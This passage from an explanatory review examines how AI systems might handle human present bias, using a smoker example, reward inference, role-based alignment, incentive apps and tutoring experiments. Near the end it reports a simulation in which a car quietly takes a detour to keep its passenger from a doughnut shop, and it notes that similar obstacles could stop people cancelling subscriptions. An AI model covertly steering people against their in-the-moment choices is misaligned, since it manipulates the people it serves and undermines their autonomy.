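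They also suggest that a fiduciary AI could learn a person's reward function by assuming one level of patience, then give advice using the same reward function and a higher level of patience. This would correct the smoker's lapses only if the level assumed during learning were right. Suppose the learner is given that the relief is worth 3 and that the smoker values the cigarette at 0.5 on Monday. It infers the size of the harm from the weight it assumes the smoker gives to the future. The last column shows what a fully patient adviser would then conclude.

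| Assumed weight on later harm | Inferred harm | Value of a cigarette to a patient adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 5 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 10 | −7 |

If the learning system models a smoker as already patient, it fits the smoking with a reward function that understates the harm. Making the adviser patient afterwards does not correct this error, because the adviser still uses that reward function.

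The same problem affects a proposal on an online forum to have experts set an AI's discount factor by hand, even above 1, to compensate for human short-sightedness. With a factor of 1.02 per year and an inferred harm of 2.5, the system would oppose smoking if the harm came at least ten years later. But it would treat a consistent smoker, for whom the harm really is 2.5, the same way. It would also keep postponing any pleasure that could wait, because the pleasure would always be worth 2 per cent more next year.

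The law sometimes avoids having to infer each person's interests. In the United States, the prudent investor rule tells trustees to follow modern portfolio theory regardless of the beneficiary's investment tastes. Benthall and Shekman imagine a court applying a similar "prudent user rule" to an addictive social media service. The service could then no longer defend itself by citing engagement as evidence of users' interests. A rule based on medical evidence would settle the smoker's case without using Monday's choices. But Benthall and Shekman warn that such standards can lead designers to ignore real differences between people, which is also the usual objection to paternalism.

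Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with the standards of its role instead of with people's preferences. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't assume certainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to them, and respects their values, which can take priority over an immediate request. The people affected would negotiate the details of these standards.

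Such an assistant would probably remind the smoker of Sunday's instruction. If the smoker insisted, buying the packet would respect their autonomy, while refusing would respect their values. The ideal doesn't specify how many times the assistant should refuse, so the negotiated standard would need to set a number.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works partly in this way, because raters often judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they want it themselves. Raters who judge how an assistant should treat someone else's request for cigarettes have no craving at that moment, so present bias should affect their judgements less than it affects a user's thumbs-up. But they may be too ready to deny other people their pleasures. Nobody appears to have compared raters' judgements with users' own ratings on cases like the smoker's.

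Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use representations of values detailed enough to separate what people care about from passing tastes and addictions. For example, an assistant might recognise that a user who asks about health wants energy and joy more than the longest possible life. They say the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

### Helping the smoker carry out the plan

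Other researchers take the person's long-term goal as given and try to make it easier to pursue. *Digital Companions for Goal-Setting, Goal-Achievement, and Self-Improvement*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a to-do list app that awards points so that each action's immediate reward matches its long-term value. The method is supposed to guarantee that the points don't reward counterproductive behaviour.

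Potential shaping can correct present bias by moving rewards earlier without changing which plan is best overall. An app for the smoker could deduct 5 points for a cigarette immediately and return them when the harm arrives. The later harm and the returned points cancel out, so on Monday the cigarette would be worth 3 − 5 = −2. This removes the preference reversal completely, but only if the smoker cares about points as much as about relief. In practice a much smaller incentive might be enough, since any incentive worth more than 0.5 on Monday would change the choice.

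In *Cognitive Prostheses for Goal Achievement* (2019), Lieder, Chen and colleagues tested incentives of this kind in four increasingly realistic experiments. The results suggest the incentives can help people make better decisions faster, procrastinate less, finish work on time and waste less time on unimportant tasks. This is the most direct experimental support for any of the proposals, but it concerns work, not addiction, and a present-biased smoker could stop opening the app.

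In related work, Lieder, Callaway and colleagues tried to train people to look further ahead. *A cognitive tutor for helping people overcome present bias* reports four online experiments with about 50 participants in each condition. Participants planned three-step routes with hidden gains and losses, and could pay $1 to reveal the amount at any location. The amounts were at most $4 at the first step, $8 at the second and $48 at the third, so it was best to check the final destinations first. When participants made a poor choice of what to reveal, the tutor made them wait and showed them a better one.

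By the end, 51 per cent of those who practised with the tutor used a nearly optimal far-sighted strategy, compared with 26 per cent of those who practised alone. The share using short-sighted strategies fell from 45 per cent to zero with the tutor, and from 38 to 9 per cent without it. Average winnings in the final test were $36.20 per round with the tutor and $24.60 without.

The training also helped with a different five-step game, with averages of $37.40 and $27.40. A third experiment reportedly found a benefit after about 24 hours, but its averages of $39.90 and $39.10 are too close to fit the very strong statistical result, so one of them is probably a misprint. In the fourth experiment, participants who practised with the tutor earned $38.00, compared with $24.20 for those who only read about the strategy. Participants who watched a video demonstration did just as well, earning $38.80.

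These experiments measured whether people looked at later rewards, not how much weight they gave them. The training may help someone who never thinks about the consequences of smoking, but the smoker in the example already knows about the harm and still gives it only half weight on Monday. Lieder and colleagues leave to future work whether the game reflects present bias in everyday life and whether the training improves real decisions.

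Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, simulated an AI that works alongside a hyperbolic discounter. The centaur of the title is a human and a machine acting together. They used a version of Evans and colleagues' grid of restaurants, in which a person asks a self-driving car to take them to the vegan restaurant they prefer but gives in to doughnuts on the way. At each step the car proposes a move, and the person either accepts it or overrides it for a small penalty.

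The person overrides a move if their own choice seems better by more than this cost. They also assume that the car will agree with them from the next step onwards. The car knows neither how steeply they discount nor how much they mind overriding it, and has to infer both. With steep discounting (k = 7.5 in the main runs), there were three outcomes:

| Cost of overriding the car | Result |
|---|---|
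| 0.2 or less | The person overrides the car and gets a doughnut |
| Between 0.21 and 0.4 | The car takes a detour that avoids the doughnut shop |
| 0.4 or more | The car drives straight to the vegan restaurant |

When overriding the car took moderate effort, the car first tried the direct route and the person overrode it. It then learned to take a detour two steps longer, which the person accepted because they didn't think saving two steps was worth the effort. This greatly improved the outcome, which the simulation measured by adding up all rewards without discounting. As in the earlier simulations, the researchers had decided in advance which preference counts.

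The method might be less effective with a real person who worked out what the car was doing. The simulated person expects the car to cooperate at the next step, but someone who knew that it would always avoid the doughnut shop might take over earlier in the journey.

For the smoker, an assistant could choose routes that avoid tobacconists or make cigarettes slightly harder to order. The cigarette is worth only 0.5 on Monday, so extra effort that counts as a loss of 0.6 would be enough to deter the smoker. Like the tax on doughnuts, it would also stop consistent smokers, and a company could use the same kind of obstacle to keep people from cancelling a subscription. Smokers could set the amount of extra effort themselves on Sunday, but a naive smoker would probably set it at zero.
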